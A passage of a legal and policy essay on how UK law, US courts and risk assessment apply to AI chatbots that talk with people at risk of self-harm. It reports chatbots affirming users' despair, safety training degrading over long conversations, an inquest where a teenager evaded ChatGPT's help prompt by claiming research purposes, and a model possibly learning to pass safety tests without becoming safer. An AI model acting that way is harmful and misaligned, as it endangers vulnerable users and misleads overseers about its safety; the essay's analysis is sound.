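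A prosecutor could try to overcome this with statistics. English criminal law sometimes lets a jury find intention where a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain. If a company knows that one in a thousand of its replies to distressed users encourages self-harm, and it sends them a million replies a year, it can expect about 1,000 harmful ones. But the courts developed that rule mainly in murder cases, and applying it to a company that is trying to lower its error rate would extend it considerably.

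Another obstacle is that section 184 does not treat the provider of an internet service as the sender of a communication that somebody transmits through it. The exemption makes sense for an email company, but a chatbot company might also rely on it, even though its own model composed the message. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will replace the offence with a broader one, which had not come into force by August 2026 and will still require intention. The new offence protects a provider from liability "by reason only of" providing the service, wording that seems less helpful to a company that also generated the message.

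Ministers have a good reason for keeping that requirement. In May 2025, the UK government explained in *Crackdown on those who assist in self-harm* that the requirement protects vulnerable people who share their own experiences of self-harm. But a chatbot has no such experiences, and restricting what it can write doesn't put anyone at risk of prosecution for speaking openly about their illness. The requirement is therefore mostly an obstacle when the text has no human author.

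Section 226 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which identifies the provider of a service, takes a simpler approach to control. It treats whoever makes a generating tool available as controlling what the tool generates. This rule applies only to two subsections, not to judgements about illegal content. Extending it to those judgements would settle who controls the chatbot but not what that company intended.

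Social media companies often avoid questions of intent by banning more than the law does. *The Bypass Strategy* (2024) argues that the Act encourages this, because moderators cannot realistically investigate criminal intent and possible defences at the scale of a large platform. A chatbot company can do the same by training its model never to encourage self-harm. But to enforce a duty about illegal content, Ofcom would have to show that the duty covers the content in question, and it can't rely on company policy to do that.

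### The power taken in 2026

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers change most of this without a new Act. They can amend any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit priority offences. The definition of an AI service covers any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if it does so only occasionally.

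The section addresses the scope problem by defining illegal AI-generated content without the rule that only user-generated content counts, so new duties could apply to a chatbot's private reply. Ministers can copy the existing duties on illegal content or write similar ones, set different rules for different kinds of AI service, and exempt some services. They can also extend the rules to services based abroad and give Ofcom powers to demand information and impose fines.

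It's less clear what ministers can do about intention. The section expressly allows them to change any provision that mentions a bot, which would include the rule about the person assumed to control it. They might, for example, tell providers to judge a reply as if a person had written it with the intention its words suggest. But the power exists to reduce the risks from *illegal* content, which for this purpose still means content that amounts to an offence. A company might argue in court that ministers cannot use the power to make a reply illegal when no offence covers it.

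The power is still unusually broad. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026), written while Parliament was considering the proposal, called it "extremely wide" because future changes would no longer need the full procedure for an Act. Regulations must go before Parliament, but MPs and peers can normally only accept or reject them as a whole.

Ministers had to produce draft regulations or report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026. On 8 December the government opened a consultation that closes on 26 January 2027. According to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government proposes a new category of AI services under Ofcom and is asking how, not whether, to close the gap in the law.

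The proposals in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) cover chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal content, then act to reduce that risk. Those that failed to do so could face the same maximum fines as other regulated services. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027, so the duties will not apply before then.

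### Legal content that harms children

The consultation concerns illegal content. The legal power behind it doesn't extend to the separate children's duties on primary priority content, which apply regardless of intent. A reply that presents self-harm as a comfort could be plainly unsuitable for a 14-year-old and still be legal.

Descriptions of the plans differ on whether content that encourages suicide and self-harm is illegal. The government includes it among the illegal material its proposals would address, while Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) gives nearly the same material as an example of content that is dangerous but not illegal. Both can be right, because the same words may be legal or illegal depending on the intention behind them. The law firm's description will probably fit chatbot output more often.

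A different law, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, gives ministers some power over legal material. It adds section 214A to the Online Safety Act, letting ministers make services prevent or restrict access by children below a chosen age, either to the whole service or to particular features. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) points out that ministers *must* use this power in whatever way they consider appropriate after a consultation that ended in May. The consultation asked about age limits, time limits and restricted features for chatbots.

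Restricting access is a blunt way to deal with harmful replies. Ministers could bar under-16s from companion chatbots or from features such as long-term memory, but this power does not directly govern how a chatbot replies to children who can still use it. Under current plans, the provider of a standalone chatbot open to 15-year-olds would have duties about illegal replies and might have to limit some features, but it would have no equivalent of social networks' duty to keep legal self-harm content away from children.

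### Extending the Act or writing separate rules

The government's main argument for extending the Act is consistency. Two chatbots can pose similar risks but face different rules only because one searches the web, which makes little sense to a parent. Britain already has a regulator with investigators, powers to demand information and several years' experience of online harm. Setting up a separate system would take longer, and companies that run both feeds and chatbots would have to follow two sets of rules.

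Rei-Anderson objects that the Act is mainly about limiting how content spreads. For example, a social network's risk assessment must consider "how easily, quickly and widely" people may disseminate content. A private chat can do serious harm even if it spreads nothing and every reply is legal, for instance by slowly persuading a lonely teenager that nobody else understands her. He also worries that duties about illegal content could lead companies to monitor private conversations, and that sites hosting thousands of downloadable models could not assess each one. He points to data protection law as an alternative, at least for sexualised images of real people.

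Some of these objections apply only to a careless extension. The 2026 power allows duties designed for AI services, so ministers don't have to ask chatbot companies how widely a reply might spread. A site that only offers models for download may not count as an AI service, since it doesn't generate anything itself. For the same reason, these duties would probably not reach someone who runs a model on their own computer. But Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons said that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate legislation he already considers too prescriptive.

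The House of Lords favoured a harsher alternative. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that peers voted in March 2026 to make it an offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. For users under 18, the banned content would have included the legal but harmful material that the children's duties cover. Companies would have had to assess and deal with identifiable risks before release, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison. The government opposed this and preferred to extend the Act.

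The peers' proposal had the clear advantage of targeting a company's decision to supply an unsafe product, so nobody would have to find intent behind each chatbot reply. Prison seems excessive for failures that even careful developers can't entirely prevent, but a regulator could enforce the same rule with fines. Extending the Act is probably the better choice for speed and consistency, provided ministers also replace the intent test for chatbot replies. They will need another power, or a new Act, to cover legal content that harms children.

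### How US courts have approached the problem

In the United States, families have tested similar questions by suing. Their first obstacle is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A judge dismissed the case that Chase Nasca's parents brought against TikTok because of this immunity.

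In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a US federal appeals court found a limit to the immunity that section 230 gives platforms for other people's speech. Nylah Anderson, aged 10, died after TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of a dangerous challenge. Her mother sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case under section 230. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and so were not protected. The court drew on a Supreme Court decision from a few weeks earlier, which had described a platform's choices about what to display as the platform's own expression. It suggested that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching.

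*Anderson* does not establish that TikTok caused Nylah's death, and it binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. Appeals courts elsewhere have applied the immunity to recommendations. The reasoning is also open to challenge, because the Supreme Court expressly did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

A family suing a chatbot company in America may not need *Anderson*, since the company's own model composes the reply. The company's best defence is probably weaker because no other user wrote the words, although the same fact helps to keep chatbots outside the UK's duties.

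If a reply is the company's own speech, however, the company can claim protection under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech. This was a central issue in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the service was dangerously designed and its characters had drawn him into a harmful dependence. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the conversations, partly because users have a right to receive speech.

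In May 2025 the trial judge, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. A lack of age checks would count as a design defect. A model's tendency to agree with a despairing user is harder to classify, because the company creates it through training but the user encounters it only as words.

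No jury or appeals court will resolve these points in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on terms they did not disclose. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, but it gave later claimants a way to argue about design instead of speech. Adam Raine's family has also argued about design in its case against OpenAI.

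## What is known about chatbots and people at risk of self-harm?

Lawsuits like the Raines' start from a death, so they cannot show how many people in distress talk to chatbots or what usually happens when they do. Surveys give a rough estimate of the number, but what usually happens is much harder to find out because the conversations are private and the companies hold the records.

### Who confides in a chatbot?

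In August and September 2026, Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that 81% of the children who use the internet had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same figure for ages 11 to 17. A Bengali-language report by bdnews24 (2026) adds that 35% of the children who use chatbots do so every day. Use has clearly grown since the June 2024 poll mentioned earlier, in which 54% of online children aged 8 to 15 had used any generative AI tool in the past year, although the two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions.

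Schoolwork is one of the main reasons children use chatbots, given by 53% of child users. A smaller group, 9% of child users or about 7% of all online children, said they used chatbots for company or someone to talk to. Children of the Digital Age warns against treating the 9% as a measure of harm. A child may enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached, and a child who asks for advice about a serious problem may never think of it as companionship. Just over a third of those aged 13 to 17 had done some kind of role-play with a chatbot.

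Adults also use chatbots for company, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Of the 2,081 adults surveyed in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot. About 12% said they had talked to AI-generated characters, and 8% reported using them for purposes related to mental health. The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, asked a broader question in a survey of 2,028 people. Briefly's *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* reports that a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, and 4% did so daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for nearly six in ten of these uses, so rules aimed only at apps sold as companions would miss most of them. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026)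 found that people who use AI tools are increasingly turning to them for personal support.

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. In *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*, Sandle (2026) describes research in which nearly 3% of adolescents in England had done so. In *Would you entrust a child's life to a chatbot?*, Hinsliff reports that the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, found that one in four 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the studies asked. A teenager who once asked a chatbot how to sleep better before an exam could count in the second survey but might not describe that as mental health support.

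The two studies agree that vulnerable teenagers use chatbots this way more than others do, which matters more for safety. A company that designs for its average young user will therefore misjudge who is asking about mental health. It also means that, as with feeds, a link between confiding in chatbots and self-harm would prove little by itself, because distress could lead to both.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning?

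In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people were in both groups.

A share of 0.15% sounds tiny, but ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. As the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculated, that makes about 1.2 million people a week:

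800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

The number of different people over a year would be higher, unless the same people showed these signs every week. The figure covers users of all ages and leaves out people who injure themselves without suicidal thoughts.

It is also quite uncertain because the people concerned are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a good test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, two hypothetical detectors might each examine 100,000 users and flag 150 of them, or 0.15%.

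| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really are at risk | 100 | 260 |
| At-risk users it finds | 80 | 130 |
| Other users it flags by mistake | 70 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 150 | 150 |

With 800 million users, the true number would be 800,000 in the first case and about 2.1 million in the second. Unless OpenAI corrects for both kinds of error, its estimate could be much too high or much too low. The company warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

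Even a perfect count would measure how many users need help, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. It records what users typed, so it would be the same however well or badly ChatGPT answered. It could even rise because the product had improved, if people who would once have told nobody began to trust it. People have suicidal thoughts whether or not they use ChatGPT, and a service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably receive messages from many of them.

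Estimating harm would first require knowing how often these users got a bad reply. OpenAI said that an update had reduced the rate of replies falling short of its standards on suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it didn't give the starting rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million people had previously received such a reply each week, the update would have cut the number from 120,000 to 42,000, but if only 1% had, it would have cut it from 12,000 to 4,200. Even knowing the starting rate wouldn't be enough to estimate harm, because a reply that falls short might be merely clumsy, and nobody would know what the person did next.

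### How well do the replies hold up in tests?

OpenAI also tested the updated model, a version of GPT-5, on conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. These are the results for suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Result for the updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians rated 630 replies | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| Software scored replies in more than 1,000 hard conversations | 91% met OpenAI's standards, against 77% for the previous GPT-5 |
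| Long conversations selected as likely to fail | Over 95% reliability |

The second test left out all the easy conversations. On the hard ones, the failure rate fell from 23% with the earlier model, which was ChatGPT's default until that autumn, to 9% with the later one. The 9% is therefore not the share of distressed users who got a bad reply. The results are more than a year old and describe a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are better evidence of how much a company can improve its replies than of how current chatbots behave.

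The scores also depend on OpenAI's idea of a good reply. The clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across the mental health topics, since professionals disagree about how directly to question somebody who is suicidal, or how soon to bring up a helpline. A score of 91% therefore measures agreement with one company's written standard, which some good clinicians would dispute.

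Software may score a model more favourably than people do. On emotional reliance, failures in the automated test fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians found only 42% fewer undesired replies. The two tests compared the new model with different older models, which could explain part of the gap. But developers should also expect a model to score well when software grades it against much the same written standard it was trained to meet.

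Outsiders can test chatbots with their own questions or by posing as a teenager, much as researchers do with feeds. Asking one question in a fresh conversation takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it tests only the first reply. In a longer simulation, the tester plays a person whose mood and requests change over many turns. This is closer to how people confide, but the result depends on how well the tester imitates someone in distress.

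Both kinds of test could miss some harm if they score replies one at a time. Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. Each answer might be sensible, even as the child gradually stops talking to those friends. This is the chatbot version of cumulative harm. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, considers both this kind of risk and individual harmful messages.

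### Why might a conversation go wrong?

The oldest suspicion about chatbots is that preference training makes them agree too readily. That is mostly harmless when someone asks for comments on a poem, but a person who believes nobody would miss them needs the chatbot to disagree. A lawyer for the Raine family, quoted by PolitiFact, said GPT-4o seemed designed to be "everybody's best friend" and to tell people that their every thought was right. This description comes from one side of a lawsuit. OpenAI's test results do not include a separate score for agreeing with a user's despair, although its written standards might penalise such replies.

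The evidence that safeguards can weaken over long conversations is firmer, because OpenAI admitted it. *Teen killed himself after ‘months of encouragement from ChatGPT’, lawsuit claims* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. A plausible reason is that each reply depends on all the text before it. The operator's instructions make up most of that text in the first exchange, but very little of it after several hundred messages, when the rest is a conversation in which dark subjects have become normal. OpenAI has measured this effect, and its figure of over 95% suggests it had largely fixed the problem on its own test cases by October 2025.

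Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. The Raines' lawsuit claims that Adam and ChatGPT exchanged up to 650 messages in a day, and about 325 of those would have been ChatGPT's replies. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, as in the invented example earlier, someone who received 325 replies a day would have a 28% chance each day of getting at least one harmful reply.

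Users can also say that a question is for fiction or research. A novelist, a nursing student and a person in crisis might type the same words, and the model has little except those words to tell them apart. Refusing all three would fail the novelist and the student, but a model that believes everyone would fail the person in crisis. A police officer told an inquest in Winchester, described below, that this had happened in a real case. That single case shows that the weakness existed in 2025, but not how common it was.

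The last suspected mechanism is emotional dependence. A chatbot is always available, can keep discussing the same subject, and, if it has a memory, can bring up what the user said last month. PolitiFact notes that in data OpenAI collected before Adam Raine's death, some users seemed to form emotional connections with ChatGPT. The AI Security Institute found that users of a forum about Character.AI companions described something like withdrawal symptoms when the service went down. These users are probably among the keenest, so their posts are weak evidence of how common dependence is. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is a better guide, but it counts signs of attachment and does not show whether attached users are more likely to harm themselves. It also does not separate the effects of memory, a friendly tone and hours of use.

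### Could chatbots also help?

Several of the same features could help. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing and doesn't react with shock. The Autonomy Institute cites early research suggesting that AI companions may relieve loneliness, especially for people who lack other support, but it also cites studies that warn of dependence. In its own survey, two in five people aged 18 to 24 had used a companion for emotional advice or therapeutic support. Only one in four said they trusted their companion completely or quite a lot, so many young people seem to confide in these systems with some scepticism.

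Whether confiding in a chatbot helps someone depends partly on whether they would otherwise have told another person. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, of whom 600 would otherwise have told nobody and 400 would have told another person. If the chatbot persuades 10% of the first group to seek help, 60 people gain. If 20% of the second group now feel they needn't tell anyone else, 80 people lose a conversation that might have protected them. If only 10% of the second group feel that way, 40 people lose that conversation, fewer than the 60 who gain.

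These numbers are invented, but some research is relevant to the real ones. The study of English adolescents that Sandle describes found that AI was adding to conventional sources of help, not replacing them. This is encouraging, though the overall pattern could hide a minority who talk only to the chatbot.

In *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Chatterjee (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29 and had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed, and we cannot tell from her messages whether she would have spoken to someone else without ChatGPT. We therefore don't know whether it took the place of a conversation that could have saved her.

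### What does the Raine lawsuit allege?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, he had started using ChatGPT for homework and over the following months began telling it about his suicidal thoughts.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months and affirmed many of his darkest thoughts. They blame the design of GPT-4o and the decision to release it. Their lawyer said they expected to present evidence that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

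Both sides can find support in the chat logs. The family's lawyers gave Adam's account data to The Washington Post, which found that ChatGPT had warned him against suicide 74 times and mentioned one method of suicide 243 times. Some of those mentions could have come in the warnings themselves. Adam was still talking about suicide after dozens of warnings, so he evidently needed something other than another warning. A jury would most want to know how ChatGPT replied when Adam was closest to acting and whether a different reply would have mattered, and neither count shows this.

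Other families have brought similar claims. 404 Media's *Tell Everyone* describes Austin Gordon, who confided in ChatGPT for months before his death. It had told him that he could always keep talking to it. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published on 1 December 2026, the father of 15-year-old Mathias Habib blames ChatGPT for convincing his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The families were then in court in San Francisco to establish whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

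In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, accusing it of various illegal practices. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their cases, share the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. The lawsuits add legal pressure, but they are not eight independent investigations.

### What have British inquests heard?

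Coroners in England have also begun to see chatbot logs. An inquest at Winchester Coroner's Court examined the death in May 2025 of Luca Walker, a teenager whose parents had not known he was struggling. Police found from his phone that he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life hours before he died. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide* reports a detective's evidence that ChatGPT's prompt to seek help could be evaded by saying the questions were for research, and that ChatGPT then gave harmful information.

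The court recorded Luca's death as suicide. That conclusion covers what he did and intended, but does not by itself settle whether the chatbot's replies contributed. The log is still important evidence because it shows a specific safeguard failing for a real child, so nobody had to infer the failure from test accounts. But Luca was already asking about suicide when the exchange began, so the log cannot show how he reached that point. He might also have found similar information elsewhere.

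Sometimes little can be learned from a chat log about why a person died, as an inquest in Bolton showed. Charlotte Leader, aged 23, had been dead for about a year when she was found. The last activity on her phone was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. A pathologist could not determine the cause of death, detectives found no clear suicidal intent, and the inquest ended with an open conclusion. It would therefore be wrong to count her death as a suicide, let alone as one caused by a chatbot. The messages do suggest that she was very isolated and turned to ChatGPT when she had no other contacts.

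Investigators can see any of this only if they can get into the person's accounts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (2025) concerns a website rather than a chatbot. The coroner found that a site Leo had visited probably reinforced his decision to end his life and so contributed to his death. Police could investigate his online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Even then, the coroner knew that Leo had read other material on the site but had no evidence of what it was. In a chatbot case, a complete chat log would supply that kind of evidence.

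### How does this compare with the evidence on feeds?

The evidence on chatbots is better than the evidence on feeds in some ways and worse in others.

| | Feeds | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What did the person receive? | Often inferred from likes and saves | In the log, if it survives |
| What did the person ask for? | Often unclear | In the log |
| What do other people receive? | Test accounts and company records give some idea | Test conversations and company estimates give some idea |
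| What would have happened otherwise? | Unknown | Unknown |

A log in which a chatbot raised the subject of suicide before the user did would be much stronger evidence against the company than one in which it answered a direct question badly.

The two kinds of evidence are equally weak in the bottom row, which is easy to forget because chatbots are so popular. If 64% of adults have recently used a chatbot, then about 64 of every 100 adults who die by suicide would have used one recently even if chatbots had no effect. This assumes that people at risk use chatbots as much as everyone else, and they may well use them more. A growing number of deaths in which police find a chatbot on the person's phone would therefore be weak evidence of harm, and what the chatbot wrote matters much more than whether the person used one.

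The logs that become public are also very unrepresentative. Families search a phone after a death, and lawyers take the cases where the messages look worst. Conversations that made someone feel better don't end up in court files. The companies could examine both kinds, but they may not have the staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review.

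A company could learn more about cause and effect by giving a model update to some users before others. Suppose OpenAI had given its October 2025 update to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest. It could then have checked whether those users were less likely to return in a worse state, or more likely to open a link to a helpline. Deaths would be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference in them, and users might do things offline that the logs don't record. The company would also knowingly leave some people with the worse version for a while, which is what the senators objected to in TikTok's experiment. That objection is weaker if the company cannot update everyone at once and if it publishes what it finds.

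## Does risk assessment carry over to chatbots?

A company that tests an update on half its users learns about a danger only after some of them have been exposed to it. The Online Safety Act requires providers of regulated services to assess risks in advance too, and to record the assessment in writing. Most of this procedure would work for a chatbot, but the lists of risk factors and much of the recommended evidence would not, because they assume that people post things for others to see.

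### Ofcom's four steps

Every regulated service must assess illegal content. A service that children are likely to use must also assess content harmful to children and keep a separate record. Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) and *Children’s Risk Assessment Guidance and Children’s Risk Profiles* (2025) recommend the same four steps for both assessments.

1. Understand the harms. The provider lists the kinds of content it must assess, then answers yes-or-no questions about its service. Each "yes" is a risk factor, such as direct messaging or a recommender system.
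2. Assess likelihood and impact. The provider gathers evidence on each kind of content and rates the risk as negligible, low, medium or high, taking account of safeguards that already work.
3. Decide on measures, put them in place and record them. If the provider rejects a measure in Ofcom's code, it records what it is doing instead.
4. Report, review and update. A named person is responsible for the assessment, and the provider reviews it at least every 12 months.

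Ofcom expects every provider to use basic evidence, such as complaints, user data and past incidents. Large services and those with several risk factors should normally add further evidence, such as product tests, moderation data, expert advice or an outside audit. If the evidence leaves a provider unsure between two risk levels, the provider should choose the higher one. Banning a kind of content isn't enough to make a service low risk for it.

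### A feed and a companion chatbot side by side

Suppose a video app has 10 million monthly UK users, 1.2 million of them children. It bans self-harm content and scans uploads for it. Suppose also that a companion chatbot has 300,000 monthly UK users. Its operator licenses the model from another company, adds a personality and long-term memory, sends notifications, and relies on users to state that they are at least 18, though 40,000 are younger.

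The table assumes that the children's duties apply to both services. It covers one harm: content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-injury.

| | Video feed | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors on Ofcom's list | About ten, including video sharing, user connections and a recommender system | Perhaps one: features that increase use |
| Other risk factors | New code words | Memory, a constant personality, a tendency to agree, long private conversations |
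| Basic evidence | Reports from users, age data, past incidents | The same, but few reports, because only the user sees a reply |
| Further evidence | Views of videos later removed, tests of ranking changes | Simulated conversations, reviews of real ones, advice from clinicians |
| Likelihood | High | Unclear until tested |
| Impact | High: severe harm, many children | High: severe harm, fewer children |
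| Risk level | High | High, unless strong evidence supports a lower rating |
| Reassess before | A new ranking model or goal | A new model, personality or memory feature |

The feed's risk rating depends on scale. If 1.2 million children each watch 90 videos a day, and 0.02% of those views are of videos that break the ban, that makes 21,600 such views a day. Ofcom gives a similar example of a service where a low percentage of children's views are of violent videos, but the risk is high because so many children use it.

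The chatbot has 40,000 child users, fewer than the 100,000 that Ofcom treats as a sign of medium risk. But Ofcom also lets providers rate a risk as high because the harm is severe, however few children it affects. Ofcom's hypothetical forum for people with eating disorders is high risk even though it has only 50,000 users.

Ofcom's list of risk factors is a poor guide to the risks of chatbots. Its 19 questions are mostly about how users find, contact and post to one another, and none are about generative AI. Ofcom tells providers that more risk factors usually mean a higher likelihood of harm, so a careless operator could count only one and conclude that its companion chatbot was safe. But Ofcom also asks providers to consider risks missing from the list.

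Ofcom had a chance to start fixing this in June 2026, when it revised the equivalent list for illegal content. The Molly Rose Foundation and the End Violence Against Women Coalition wanted generative AI included. Ofcom declined for now, saying it would need to consider many kinds of harm at once, which would delay the changes on self-harm. It did add research on chatbots to its evidence on suicide and self-harm. Operators may still find little research to rely on, since Ofcom (2026) acknowledges that little is known about how people perceive and trust chatbots.

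The children's assessment applies only if a service is "likely to be accessed by children". The surveys leave little doubt that children use general-purpose chatbots, but the test doesn't establish what they use them for. An assessor can infer something about what children do on a gaming service from its category, but a child may use the same general-purpose chatbot for homework and to talk about self-harm. An operator that assessed only the main use would concentrate on schoolwork and miss the 9% of child users who want company or someone to talk to. Ofcom's requirement to consider unintended uses therefore matters more for chatbots than for most services.

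### What carries over

Putting a named person in charge works equally well for recommender systems and chatbots. So does recording the reasons for each rating, which lets a regulator or coroner see later what the company knew. For a chatbot, the record should also identify the model version and the operator's instructions, so that it's clear which product the company assessed.

The Act requires providers to consider different age groups separately, along with people whose characteristics put them at greater risk. This suits chatbots because vulnerable teenagers seem more likely than others to confide in them. Providers must also assess features that affect how much children use a service. That wording would cover a companion chatbot that stores what a child says about their troubles and sends follow-up messages about them, although Parliament probably had autoplay in mind.

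Providers must already reassess risks before making a significant change to a service. Ofcom gives generative AI as an example of a feature they must account for when adding it to a service children use. In a bulletin republished by Global Dating Insights as *Ofcom Online Safety Bulletin December 2025* (2025), Ofcom said it would monitor whether companies assess the risks before introducing AI features.

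### Counting conversations instead of posts

A video platform can sample views to work out how many were of harmful videos. It can also measure how long a video stayed up and how far it spread. A chatbot has no stock of posts to sample, and a reply that one person reads doesn't spread.

An operator could instead calculate the share of all replies that are unsafe, but this would hide the problem. Suppose the 300,000 users of the companion chatbot each receive 300 replies a month, or 90 million in total. In 6,000 conversations, somebody shows signs of being at risk of self-harm, and 120 of those conversations contain one unsafe reply each. That is one unsafe reply in 750,000, which sounds excellent. But it is also one in every 50 conversations where safety mattered most. A more useful measure is:

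unsafe conversation rate = at-risk conversations with at least one unsafe reply ÷ all at-risk conversations

The rate here is 120 ÷ 6,000, or 2%. An assessor also needs the number of at-risk conversations, because a 2% rate means 120 bad conversations a month on this service but far more on a popular one. Operators can estimate the rate before release with simulated conversations, then check it against real ones.

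The measure depends on finding the at-risk conversations, and those a detector misses may well be more likely to contain unsafe replies. Suppose the operator's detector finds 4,000 of the 6,000 at-risk conversations, and 1% of the 4,000 contain an unsafe reply. In the 2,000 it misses, users hint at their feelings instead of stating them, and 4% contain an unsafe reply. The operator would report 1% when the true rate was 2%. This could happen if the same software misses the hints both when choosing replies and when measuring their safety.

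An operator could also lower the rate of harmful replies by ending every conversation that mentions self-harm. The operator should therefore count failures to offer support as well as harmful encouragement, and report the most dangerous replies separately from clumsy ones. It should also separate results for short and long conversations, since safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Even then, a rate based on single conversations would miss a companion chatbot that draws someone away from their friends over several months.

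### When the model changes

Ofcom counts a new machine-learning model in a recommender system, or a new goal such as longer viewing time, as a likely significant change. Replacing a chatbot's model is at least as important. Both kinds of update can affect every user at once, but a recommender update leaves existing posts and moderators' decisions about them in place. After a chatbot's model is replaced, the operator's old test results apply to a product it no longer offers.

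Ofcom's guidance doesn't require a new assessment for very minor or routine changes, which is sensible because no company could repeat the whole exercise every day. But the size of a change to a language model is a poor predictor of its effect. Adding one sentence that tells a character never to contradict the user could alter how it responds to a user in despair, whereas a major engineering project to make the model faster might not affect its replies at all.

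An operator could instead run the same set of simulated at-risk conversations before every release, and begin a full reassessment if the results worsened by more than a preset limit. In the example above, a rise in the unsafe conversation rate from 2% to 3% would mean 60 more unsafe conversations a month. Ofcom already uses this idea for feeds, where a test showing a significant effect on risk can itself trigger a new assessment. The operator would need to keep some of the conversations secret from whoever trains the model, or the model might learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

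### Who assesses a licensed model?

Most large platforms build their own recommender systems, so one company can both assess a feed and change it. The companion chatbot involves two companies, and each has only part of the information needed for the risk assessment.

| | Model developer | App operator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | How it trained the model and where tests found weaknesses | Who uses the app, what they complain about, and what its characters are like |
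| Can change | The model's general behaviour | Instructions, memory, age checks and extra filters |
| May not know | That an app has turned the model into a companion for lonely people | That the developer has altered the model |

Under the Online Safety Act, the duty to assess falls on the provider of the service, which for a companion app would normally be the operator. This makes sense because harm depends on the finished product. A model that reliably suggests a helpline in the developer's tests might stop doing so once the operator instructs it to stay in character. But a small operator can't inspect how the model was trained, and may have little power to demand information from the developer.

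A workable rule would give each company the duties it can carry out. The developer would test every version on at-risk conversations, share the results, and give notice before changing a model that operators already use. The operator would test the complete app and report serious failures to the developer. It would also need the right to keep the old version while it reassessed the app, unless the update fixed an urgent danger. If the operator runs a copy of a freely downloadable model, the developer can't change that copy remotely, even to repair it, so the operator would have to carry out most of these duties.

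### How the EU and Australia divide the work

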